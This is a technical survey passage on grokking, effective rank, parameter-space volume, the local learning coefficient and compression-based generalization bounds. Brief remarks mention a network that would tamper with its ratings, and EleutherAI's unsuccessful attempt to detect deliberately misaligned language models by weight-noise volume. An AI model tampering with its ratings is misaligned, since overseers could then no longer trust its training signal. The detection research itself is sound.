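If a training run is reproducible, the training code, the random seed and the number of steps are enough to recreate the weights exactly. The arithmetic data also come from a short program. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore at most the length of this code plus a few bits for the step number, both before and after grokking, so the rise and fall should not be read as a change in Kolmogorov complexity.

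The loss tolerance creates a similar problem. Ideally, the measure would be the length of the shortest network whose training loss is within ε of the original's. A memorizing network and a generalizing one both have a training loss near zero, so almost the same networks qualify for both, and the shortest has almost the same length. The measured size falls during grokking only because the search is limited to truncated and rounded versions of the current weights. The experiment therefore shows that the weights can be truncated and rounded into a short network with similar training loss after grokking, but not while the network is memorizing.

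This matters when comparing two goals by compressing the networks that have them. If both goals produce the same behaviour in training, a tolerance based on training loss lets the compressor remove the parts of the network that distinguish them. For example, a network that would tamper with its ratings given the chance might compress to one that never would. So the tolerance has to cover inputs on which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

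### When the rank falls

If a preference for simplicity produces grokking, one might expect the network to become simpler before it generalizes. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* using effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses. To compute it, one divides each singular value by the sum of all the singular values, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and raises e to that power. A matrix with k equal singular values has an effective rank of k, while shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give about 2.8.

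They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. In 29 of them, test accuracy reached 95%, the threshold they use for the onset of grokking. All 29 had memorized the training set by step 250, but the onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This gap is long enough that the timing can show whether the fall in rank follows memorization or grokking.

Weight decay shrank the weights by 0.1% per step, so only 2% of the initial random values remained by step 4,000. Those values were spread over all directions, and losing them lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value whether or not the network later generalized. To exclude this early drop, Mehendale and Chopra measured the fall in effective rank from step 4,000 onwards. They measured it in the matrix that feeds the transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately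 after attention.

The fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late (the correlation between the two times was 0.99). From step 4,000 to the end, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in seven that memorized without grokking. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which may account for part of the difference.

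However, the fall began when test accuracy averaged 34%, about 1,900 steps before the onset, and 63% of it came after the onset. In these transformers, then, compression accompanies the later part of the transition.

The order was clearer in a simpler network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its effective rank stayed close to 116 while test accuracy rose from 37% to 95%. The rank began to fall only about 6,400 steps later, so a fall in effective rank is not always necessary for generalization.

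### Forcing a low rank

Timing alone can't establish cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also capped the rank of a matrix from the start of training. They replaced W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank can't exceed r. If low rank caused generalization, the cap should make it start earlier. The transformer's final solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input matrix and 8 in the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a list of 128 values. Nearly all the caps were high enough to allow this solution.

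| Matrix | Highest possible rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none replaced | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| feed-forward input | full (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| feed-forward input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| feed-forward input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| feed-forward input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| feed-forward input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| embedding | full (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
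| embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Capping the feed-forward matrix at rank 32 made almost no difference, and tighter caps delayed grokking or made it less reliable. With the embedding capped, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. The results are noisy, since four of five runs grokked with the embedding capped at rank 24 but only one of five did at rank 32. But no cap made grokking faster than in the control without also making it less reliable.

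The controls are needed because writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains, even when the product can still have full rank. Gradient steps on the two factors act like steps on the product with an adaptive learning rate and momentum, and weight decay on the factors penalizes the product's singular values. In the transformer, factorizing the feed-forward matrix delayed the onset of grokking from 10,500 to 14,100 steps. In the simpler network, factorizing the first layer brought it forward from about 12,500 steps to 1,667.

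Capping the rank at 32 made grokking 2.5 times slower than in the control, a factorized network at full rank. The capped network grokked at 4,133 steps, three times faster than the ordinary network, so without the control, low rank would have seemed to speed up grokking.

A penalty on the singular values produced the same result without any factorization. It lowered the simpler network's effective rank before the onset from 116 to 79 and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

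All these interventions started at the first training step, before the network could have found the directions that the solution needs. They show that imposing low rank from the start doesn't help, but compression might still help once the network has learned part of the solution.

### Studies that found a different order

Several other studies from 2026 measured the order of events, and some found that compression came first. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) and *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) measured how many directions are used by the activations, which are the signals inside a network as it processes inputs. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured the effective rank of the embedding, and *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the overall size of the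 weights.

| Study | What falls | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra | effective rank of feed-forward input weights | fastest about 900 steps after 95% test accuracy |
| Truong | effective rank of embedding weights | settles at least 10,000 steps after 90% test accuracy, in networks without attention |
| Truong and colleagues | spread of activations over directions | drops about 1,020 steps before 99% test accuracy |
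| Kazanskii | number of directions activations use | halves by steps 15,000–25,000; near-perfect test accuracy comes at 250,000–500,000 |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* | size of the weights | lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a delay |

The studies disagree partly because they place the moment of generalization at different points. A fall that starts when test accuracy is 34% comes after generalization has begun but before accuracy reaches 99%. The drop that Truong and colleagues report 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy is therefore compatible with Mehendale and Chopra's timing. In addition, activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights, and can concentrate in a few directions while the weight matrices keep a high rank.

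The result also depends on where the measurement starts. In a transformer without layer normalization, Truong found that 87% of the fall in the embedding's rank had happened by the time of grokking. Truong measured from the random initial weights, so this figure includes the fall that weight decay causes by erasing them. If Mehendale and Chopra's averages for the feed-forward matrix were measured the same way, roughly 70% of the fall would come before the onset, instead of 37%. Adding only layer normalization reduced Truong's figure from 87% to 25%, so whether the rank falls mostly before or after grokking also depends on the architecture.

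Truong's results also show that measuring complexity at a single checkpoint can miss large differences. Two settings of the same network had embedding ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked, but 42 and 12, respectively, after much more training.

The fall in the size of the weights is weak evidence about what causes generalization. Weight decay also shrinks the weights of networks that never generalize, so a fall between memorization and generalization is expected whether or not it helps the network generalize. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports a more useful test, in which a network that had already grokked a task with nested brackets kept its accuracy when training continued without weight decay. Weight decay was driving the later compression, but the network didn't need that compression to keep generalizing.

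Two of the studies intervened on the activations. Kazanskii added a penalty on variation outside a chosen number of directions, starting at step 2,000 in networks without attention. On addition, the average time to grok fell from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a factor of 52. In transformers, the best settings sped up grokking by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

These effects are large, but the comparison was with ordinary training, not with a similar penalty that leaves the number of directions alone. Allowing 64 of the 128 directions worked as well as allowing 16, and allowing eight or fewer was slower and less reliable, so it is doubtful that the benefit came from having few directions. The penalty also worked less well on addition when it began very early, which may partly explain why Mehendale and Chopra's caps, imposed from the first step, did not help.

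Truong and colleagues tried to prevent compression instead. During training, they mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's, which kept the activations spread out and delayed grokking from 14,360 to 19,420 steps on average. When they also made the size of the weights follow the same course as in normal training, the average rose to 22,664 steps among the 28 of 30 runs that grokked. But mixing examples also makes the task harder to learn, which could delay grokking by itself. In networks without attention, they saw the activations concentrate but no grokking, so this kind of compression isn't sufficient either.

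### From rank back to description length

Rank and description length can differ widely, so the experiments on rank don't settle the question for description length. The 128 × 128 identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank, 128, but can be described in one line. Multiplying a random column by a random row gives a matrix of the same size with an effective rank of 1, but describing it takes about 255 numbers. DeMoss and colleagues found that effective rank and compressed size both fell when their networks generalized, but compressed size also depends on rounding and on patterns that bzip2 can find.

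Another measurement by Mehendale and Chopra is closer to lossy compression. They counted how many of a matrix's largest terms they had to keep for the network's outputs to change by no more than 10%. Like DeMoss and colleagues' method, this truncates a matrix until the network's performance suffers. In the transformers, the count fell from 27–53 per matrix, when test accuracy was 16%, to 8–13 at the end. For three of the four matrices, the count had fallen halfway by 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60%. So in the same runs, the number of directions the network needs falls earlier than effective rank, and roughly together with the rise in test accuracy.

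The same experiments show how a tolerance can make a network appear to have compressed. In the simpler network, the number of directions needed to preserve test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 after generalization, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at 122. The network had become more confident, so its outputs could change more before any answer became wrong. A loss tolerance can have a similar effect, since a confident network can be altered more before its loss rises by a fixed amount. In the transformers, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs also fell, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole fall that DeMoss and colleagues measured, but they did not test for this.

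Nobody has capped compressed size the way the rank-cap experiments capped rank. The closest attempt is the training method of DeMoss and colleagues, which encourages networks to be easy to truncate and round. Those networks grokked, but so did the ones trained with weight decay alone, so the experiment can't show that the method caused them to generalize.

Training could also prefer short solutions even if complexity falls late. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside one network. The memorizing circuit forms quickly, while the generalizing circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then favours the generalizing circuit, and the memorizing circuit shrinks. Test accuracy can start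 to rise while both circuits are present, so the network need not become simpler until the memorizing circuit has mostly gone.

Varma and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example and a generalizing one does not, so memorizing should take less weight below some critical number of examples. When they continued training a grokked network on a small enough subset of its data, it went back to memorizing and its test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, test accuracy improved late in training but only partly, reaching 83% in one case.

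This is better evidence of a preference than the timing of any fall, because the experiment changes which solution needs smaller weights, and training switches to that solution. But Varma and colleagues measured the size of the weights, and DeMoss and colleagues showed that small weights can still hold a lot of detail. The preference also doesn't fully explain grokking, since Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network grokked at the same step with or without weight decay.

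## Measuring the volume of parameter space around a trained network

Compressing a network means looking for one set of weights that still works and has a short description. Researchers can also ask how many sets of weights would work. If networks throughout a large region of parameter space around a trained network behave in nearly the same way, a description of that behaviour can specify the weights less precisely, so it takes fewer bits. Local volume is the share of parameter space that this region occupies.

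### From volume to bits

The bits-back argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp published in 1993, converts a volume into a code length. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible weight settings, all equally probable beforehand, and 2^12 of them behave almost identically. A sender and a receiver both have a set of images, and the sender wants to transmit the images' labels.

1. The sender trains a network on the labels and finds the region of 2^12 good settings.
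2. Any setting in the region will do, so the sender uses the next 12 bits of some other message to pick one.
3. The sender transmits that setting, which takes 20 bits, and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions.
4. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the training on them and finds the same region.
5. The receiver checks which of the 2^12 settings the sender picked and so recovers the 12 bits of the other message.

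The setting took 20 bits to send but carried 12 bits that the sender had to transmit anyway, so its net description length is 8 bits. The region's share of all settings is 2^12/2^20 = 2^−8, and the net description length is −log₂ of that share. For continuous weights, the share is usually the probability that freshly drawn initial weights would land in the region.

This code gives no advantage to round numbers. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the weight in the earlier example, which works anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits to encode, wherever in that range training stops. A network in which every weight can vary twice as widely needs one bit less per weight.

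### The volume and the rate at which it shrinks

The size of the region depends on how much change counts as "nearly the same". As the tolerance ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can produce the same predictions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain the coefficient in bits: halving the tolerance adds λ bits to the description.

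Suppose the loss of a two-weight model is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. When every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks can have a λ much lower than that, because many changes to their weights cancel out or do nothing.

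The volume and the LLC can rank two solutions in opposite orders. For example, solution A could have volume 2^−30 × ε^2 and solution B could have volume 2^−10 × ε^3.

| Tolerance ε | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 50 | 40 |
| 2^−20 | 70 | 70 |
| 2^−30 | 90 | 100 |

A has the lower LLC, so it will have the shorter description once the tolerance is small enough. At a tolerance of about one in a thousand, though, B's description is still shorter. The LLC leaves out the constant c, which can change the description length by many bits at any tolerance that matters in practice.

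Researchers usually estimate the LLC by running a noisy version of gradient descent near the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The method has worked well in practice, but no theorem guarantees that this process converges, according to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026).

### Estimating the volume from random directions

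To measure the volume itself, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, test how far they can move a network's weights before its behaviour changes:

1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move in that direction until the network's output probabilities differ from the original ones by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. This means that encoding the original network's outputs with the altered network's probabilities would waste 0.014 bits per prediction. Call the distance r.
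3. Repeat for a hundred or more directions.
4. Combine the distances into a volume. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a volume proportional to r^d, so the simplest estimate averages r^d over the directions.

Some changes to the weights never affect the outputs, such as changes to a weight attached to a pixel that is blank in every test image. The region extends infinitely in those directions, so Scherlis and Belrose measure its volume as the probability that a random initialization falls inside it, which is always finite.

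The simple average is correct in principle, but in practice it is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √(1 × 100) = 10. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes make it reach the boundary at a distance of about 1.41. With 1,000 parameters, the estimate is too small by a factor of (10/1.41)^1000, or about 10^849. Directions that extend far enough to correct the average are so rare that no feasible sample contains one.

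Preconditioning makes these directions more common in the sample. The researcher stretches each random direction along the weights that seem to matter little, then corrects the average for sampling those directions too often. If the stretching matched the ellipsoid exactly, every direction would give the right volume. Scherlis and Belrose choose the stretching using a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. A weight with small gradients can probably move a long way without changing the outputs.

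Preconditioners are easy to compare because the method almost never overestimates the volume. The chance of exceeding the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so the larger estimate is the more accurate one. But the method gives only a lower limit on the volume, and hence an upper limit on the number of bits. It also counts only points that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without leaving the region.

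### Three networks and a poisoned one

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 parameters, a version of the image network ConvNeXt with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million. Preconditioning with Adam's averages raised the estimates for all three. For the smallest network, they also tried preconditioning with the full matrix of second derivatives, which should describe the shape of the region better, but it hardly improved on using no preconditioner, and they could not explain why.

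Local volume generally fell during training, as expected if a network that has learned more takes more bits to describe. To see whether volume also reflects generalization, they trained a second ConvNeXt network with an extra loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a set of "poison" images. This network still fit the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones, and its local volume ended up smaller than the normal network's. The difference appeared even when they compared outputs only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behave alike.

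Earlier in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, until about step 30,000, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose's explanation is that the poison term at first only slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A difference in volume can therefore indicate which of two networks will generalize better only if both fit the training data about equally well.

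EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, later tried to use local volume to study inductive biases. In untrained networks, more layers and larger weights did not reduce the volume, although Teney and colleagues had found that both make the functions of many networks more complex. On modular addition, networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

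In a second attempt, EleutherAI looked for misaligned language models. Models that plan strategically might be more sensitive to small changes in their weights, so the group compared models deliberately trained to be misaligned with aligned ones. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less under weight noise, and the measure separated the two kinds of model poorly. Adding noise to the activations did separate them. EleutherAI also tried flagging individual inputs with small volumes as anomalous, but this scored 0.38, where guessing scores 0.5. It then said it had no current plans to pursue local volume further.

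### Checking the number of bits per parameter

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of initial weights would land in Pythia 31M's region with a probability of one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Converted into bits, that is

3.6 × 10^8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.2 billion bits,

or about 39 bits for each of its 31 million parameters. Simply storing the weights takes 32 bits each at ordinary precision, about 1.0 billion bits in all, and reproduces the network exactly. As a code, the estimate is therefore longer than the uncompressed file.

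One likely reason is that the estimate is still far too small, even with preconditioning. Another is the choice of prior. The initial weights come from a Gaussian centered on zero, so a trained weight five standard deviations from zero takes about 18 more bits to describe than one near zero, at any precision.

Raising the tolerance a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 nat, would shorten the description by only about 3.3 bits per parameter, because over most of the range tested the volume grew roughly as the tolerance to the power d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

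A network with no redundant weights would also have an exponent of d/2. LLC estimates for real networks are far lower, and Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the bell-curve prior. The method itself may also contribute, because nearly every random direction changes some weights that matter. The distance to the edge therefore grows as the square root of the tolerance, and r^d grows as the tolerance to the power d/2, even if half of the axes are perfectly flat.

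None of this rules out comparing two networks of the same design, since the errors they share cancel. But an unshared error of a thousandth of a bit per parameter would add up to 31,000 bits.

### Code length and the LLC

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to description length with a theorem. They construct a two-part code as follows:

1. Make a finite list of the model's possible predictors, dense enough that every predictor is within ε of one on the list.
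2. Give each listed predictor a codeword of −log₂ V bits, where V is the share of parameter space that behaves like it to within about ε. Since V shrinks as ε^λ, this is about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.
3. Set ε to about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Using a listed predictor instead of the best one then wastes about 1/n of a bit per example, or about one bit in total. A denser list would lengthen the codewords without shortening the data part, and a sparser one would waste more bits on the data than it saved.

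The code is therefore longer than the best possible encoding of the data by λ log₂ n bits, plus terms that grow more slowly. If the LLC were 100 and there were a billion examples, the excess would be about 3,000 bits, and each doubling of the data would add 100. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although it is more reasonable if each example is a whole block of text.

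They also derived a prediction about quantization, which means rounding every weight to one of a limited number of values. A solution with a higher LLC has a smaller volume of low-loss parameter space around it, so it should need finer rounding. To leading order, keeping the rise in loss below ε takes (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, then compared it with the estimated LLC. Within each model, the points lay close to a straight line over a large part of training (R² of at least 0.98), though they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

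This is weaker support for the theory than the R² suggests, because any two quantities that grow together during training could correlate like this. The LLC and the fineness of rounding both rise steadily, and plotting the rounding against the training step gives similar curves. The number of bits doesn't match the formula either. An LLC can't exceed d/2, so at a tolerance of 0.5 the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, but rounding each weight to one of two values already takes one bit. Terms that the formula leaves out must matter a lot at this tolerance.

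Urdshals and colleagues also warn that their LLC estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, are unrealistic and change with the settings of the random walk. Taken literally, an LLC below 1,000 would give a code shorter than 37,000 bits for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. For Pythia 31M, that is over 30,000 times shorter than the code length from local volume, and neither figure is usable as an absolute description length.

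### Is the Bayesian bias a bias towards short programs?

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on both of these LLC papers, had argued earlier that the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning favors more than short descriptions. When solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning gives more probability to those with lower LLC, and Murfet constructed a case in which this preference favors something besides brevity.

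The learner has to find a program that makes a universal computer reproduce some data. Each symbol of the program has a small probability, ε, of being misread each time the computer uses it. These probabilities are the adjustable parameters, so we can calculate how quickly the loss rises near an error-free program. If one misreading makes the output wrong, the loss rises as ε² and the symbol adds 1/2 to the LLC. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of a symbol, the loss rises more slowly and the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2).

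A program can tolerate a misreading by running the same computation three times and taking a majority vote. Suppose a program has 60 symbols, all unprotected, and that the symbols' contributions to the LLC add up. Its LLC is then 60/2 = 30. If the vote takes 12 more symbols and protects the original 60 against one misreading, the longer program's LLC is at most 60/3 + 12/2 = 26. With a million examples, the difference of 4 amounts to about 80 bits, so Bayesian learning would strongly favor the longer program.

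One critic objected that Bayesian learning with typical models is well understood as a bias towards short descriptions, and that this account needs only some caveats for neural networks. Murfet replied that it depends on models in which each parameter setting gives different predictions. In neural networks, different settings can give the same predictions, so intuitions from those models can be badly wrong. But Murfet agreed that the example might not be typical, and acknowledged that nobody knows how closely neural network training follows Bayesian learning. It is also unknown whether that training favours error correction.

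Another reader pointed out that the later theorem by Urdshals and colleagues gives the general treatment of description length that Murfet had said was missing, and Murfet agreed. The disagreement is therefore partly about which code should measure description length. The theorem's code assigns short codewords to predictors that occupy a lot of parameter space, so predictors with low LLC have short descriptions by construction. The error-correcting program is long only when written as a string of symbols. Hubinger's argument about goals uses the length of an algorithm written as a program, and the theorem does not connect that length to volume.

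*From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, examines how far the two kinds of length agree. It proves that a Bayesian learner's total prediction error is at most the error of any chosen network, plus a small tolerance per example, plus −log₂ of the share of parameter space that matches that network. The bound has the same form as the classic one for learning over programs, with volume in place of program length. It also holds when the inputs change after training, but only because the parameters must match the network on every possible input, which makes the volume smaller. It is still an open question whether any architecture gives functions roughly the probability that their shortest programs would give them. Architectures in general probably don't, since a family of polynomials also counts as an architecture in this proof.

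*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* raises a more basic objection, that the theory offers no explanation of why neural networks do well on new data.

### Does training follow volume?

The volume hypothesis holds that, among solutions with low training loss, gradient descent tends to find the ones that occupy the most parameter space. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of each set of weights depends only on its loss and its prior probability. Scherlis and Belrose start from this form but think it is probably false for real networks.

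They give two reasons why training does not sample networks from the posterior. First, gradient descent with suitable random noise would eventually do so, but it would take unrealistically long to visit every region in proportion to its volume. Second, ordinary SGD produces the wrong distribution even within one region. If the loss curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another, the posterior is 10 times wider in the shallow direction. But networks that start equally spread in both directions and follow the gradient converge much faster in the steep one. By the time their spread in the shallow direction has fallen by 10%, it is about 34,000 times their spread in the steep direction. Noise could correct this if it were equal in all directions, but in real training it is stronger in steep ones.

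Scherlis and Belrose find weaker forms more plausible. For two regions A and B, both with low training loss, they write

log (odds of A over B) = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio).

The density ratio is how much more often training reaches a typical point in A than a typical point in B, relative to the prior. A weaker hypothesis is that the volume term is larger than the density ratio. If A is 2^50 times larger than B, but training reaches a typical point in B 2^60 times more often than one in A, B is still the more likely outcome. Nobody has measured the density ratio for large networks. In the small binary networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, gradient descent generalized better than random parameter settings that fit the same data, so volume alone did not predict the outcome.

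Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested the volume hypothesis by varying the amount of training data. They estimated volume from how far a network's parameters could move before its loss on 60 images of handwritten digits passed a threshold. Networks trained on just those 60 images had much larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, but their accuracy on new images was only 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. This fits the volume hypothesis, since training on 60 images finds the larger region, but it contradicts the idea that larger regions generalize better. In a two-part code for so few images, specifying the better network would take more extra bits than it would save in encoding the data.

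The pattern was less clear in modular arithmetic and in separating points on a spiral, where training sometimes found networks with smaller volumes than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions might together have more volume than a few large ones. That would reconcile these results with the hypothesis, but their method measures one region at a time, so it cannot test this explanation.

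They also found that volume shrank steadily during grokking, while test accuracy rose. By this measure the network's description gets longer as it generalizes, whereas DeMoss and colleagues found that its compressed size shrinks. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that the generalizing solution has a lower LLC than the memorizing one. They derived exact formulas for the LLC of small networks whose neurons square their input. For addition modulo 97, each distinct neuron has 291 weights, but one combination of changes to those weights leaves its output the same, so the neuron adds 290/2 = 145 to the LLC. A solution that uses fewer distinct neurons is therefore simpler by this measure.

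Fan and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict this, because a solution can have both a lower LLC and a smaller volume at a given tolerance. They also sampled random directions without the preconditioning that Scherlis and Belrose found necessary. Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution Bayesian learning prefers from when SGD moves to it, and their formulas cover only the first question.

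Wang and Murfet ran the most direct test of whether SGD responds to the LLC. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so the nesting rule and a rule that only counts brackets fit the data equally well. They then tested each network on the omitted strings to see which rule it had learned. With the original data, most networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

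Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other, and added similar strings to the data. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of networks that used the nesting rule and hardly affected the others. All 100 networks trained on this data learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. A second set of strings, meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule, instead lowered the LLC of both rules, but lowered it more for the nesting rule. This still favoured nesting, and average accuracy rose to 50%.

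In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose LLC had become relatively lower, even though both rules still classified every training string correctly. This supports the idea that SGD responds to the LLC or to something closely related. However, adding strings also changes the gradients throughout training, and a network trained on thousands of strings that can be rejected by counting alone may simply learn to count sooner. Separating these explanations would require changing a rule's LLC without changing how quickly networks learn it.

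## Turning a compressed network into a generalization bound

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The Occam bound is one that depends on description length, and it applies to any network that someone has compressed in a code fixed beforehand. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a version that comes to this when the error lies between 0 and 1:

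true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

- The training error is the share of the n training examples that the network gets wrong.
- The true error is the share it would get wrong among new examples from the same source.
- L is the size of the compressed network in bits. Multiplying by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to nats.
- 2 ln L is a small penalty, because the decoder also has to know where the compressed file ends.
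- δ is the accepted risk that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. A common choice is 0.05.

### Deriving the bound

The proof takes four steps:

1. Take a network that someone chose before seeing the data. Its mistakes on the n examples are like n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
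2. A trained network was not chosen before seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that training might have produced. By the union bound, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate chances.
3. Divide the accepted risk δ among the networks, giving each a share of 2^−L. The Kraft inequality ensures that the shares add up to no more than δ.
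4. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^−L and solve for t. This gives the square root in the bound, apart from the penalty for marking the end of the file.

The 2^−L prior only divides the accepted risk among networks, so the bound holds whether or not short networks are more probable. Any other division fixed in advance would also give a valid bound, though it would change how tight the bound is for each network. L must also include any choices made after seeing the data. For example, if researchers try 16 settings and keep the best, recording which one they kept adds four bits to L.

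For networks with no training errors, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a version without the square root. A network with a true error of t gets all n examples right with probability (1 − t)^n, which is at most e^(−tn). The same steps then give

true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

### How short the description has to be

Suppose a network compresses to 80,000 bits, an invented figure, and δ is 0.05. The numerator in the first bound is then 55,452 + 23 + 3 = 55,478 nats, almost all of it from the description length. With 2,554 training examples, the square root is about 3.3, so the bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With a million examples, the square root is about 0.17. A network with 2% training error would then have a true error of at most 19%.

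Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error from guessing. DeMoss and colleagues trained on 2,554 examples in their modular addition experiments, and their bounds stayed vacuous despite their compression method. With so few examples, a network would have to fit into about 185 bits to bring the square root down to 0.17.

On yes/no questions, guessing gives an error of 0.5, so the bound is only useful if the description is shorter than about 0.72 bits per training example. A lookup table that stores one bit per label never gets a useful bound, however many examples it stores, because its training error is zero but the square-root term is at least √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59.

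Description length enters the bound only because the error is measured on the training examples. For examples not used in training, the first step of the proof is enough. A test on 10,000 fresh examples gives a margin of about 0.012 for a network of any size. A test set is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know a network's error. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why good performance on the training data carries over to new data.

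### From documents to tokens

The bound multiplies its square root by the width of the range in which the loss can fall. It did not apply to language models at first, because their loss grows without limit as the probability they give the correct next token approaches zero. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits.

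The examples also have to be independent, and neighbouring words are not, so Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one data point. This left far fewer data points than the model had parameters. Ordinary compression wasn't enough, so they trained GPT-2 models from scratch in a form that was easy to compress. Training could change each large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, and a much shorter list of numbers determined all their entries. A random seed can recreate everything else, so the compressed file needs only the short list, with each number rounded to one of a few values.

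For a model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a pretrained language model, but the model was poor. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token.

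A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it, so every token can count as a data point. This made n much larger, which let them use models that other people had trained normally, with each weight rounded to a few bits.

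| Model | Data point | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million, trained normally | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

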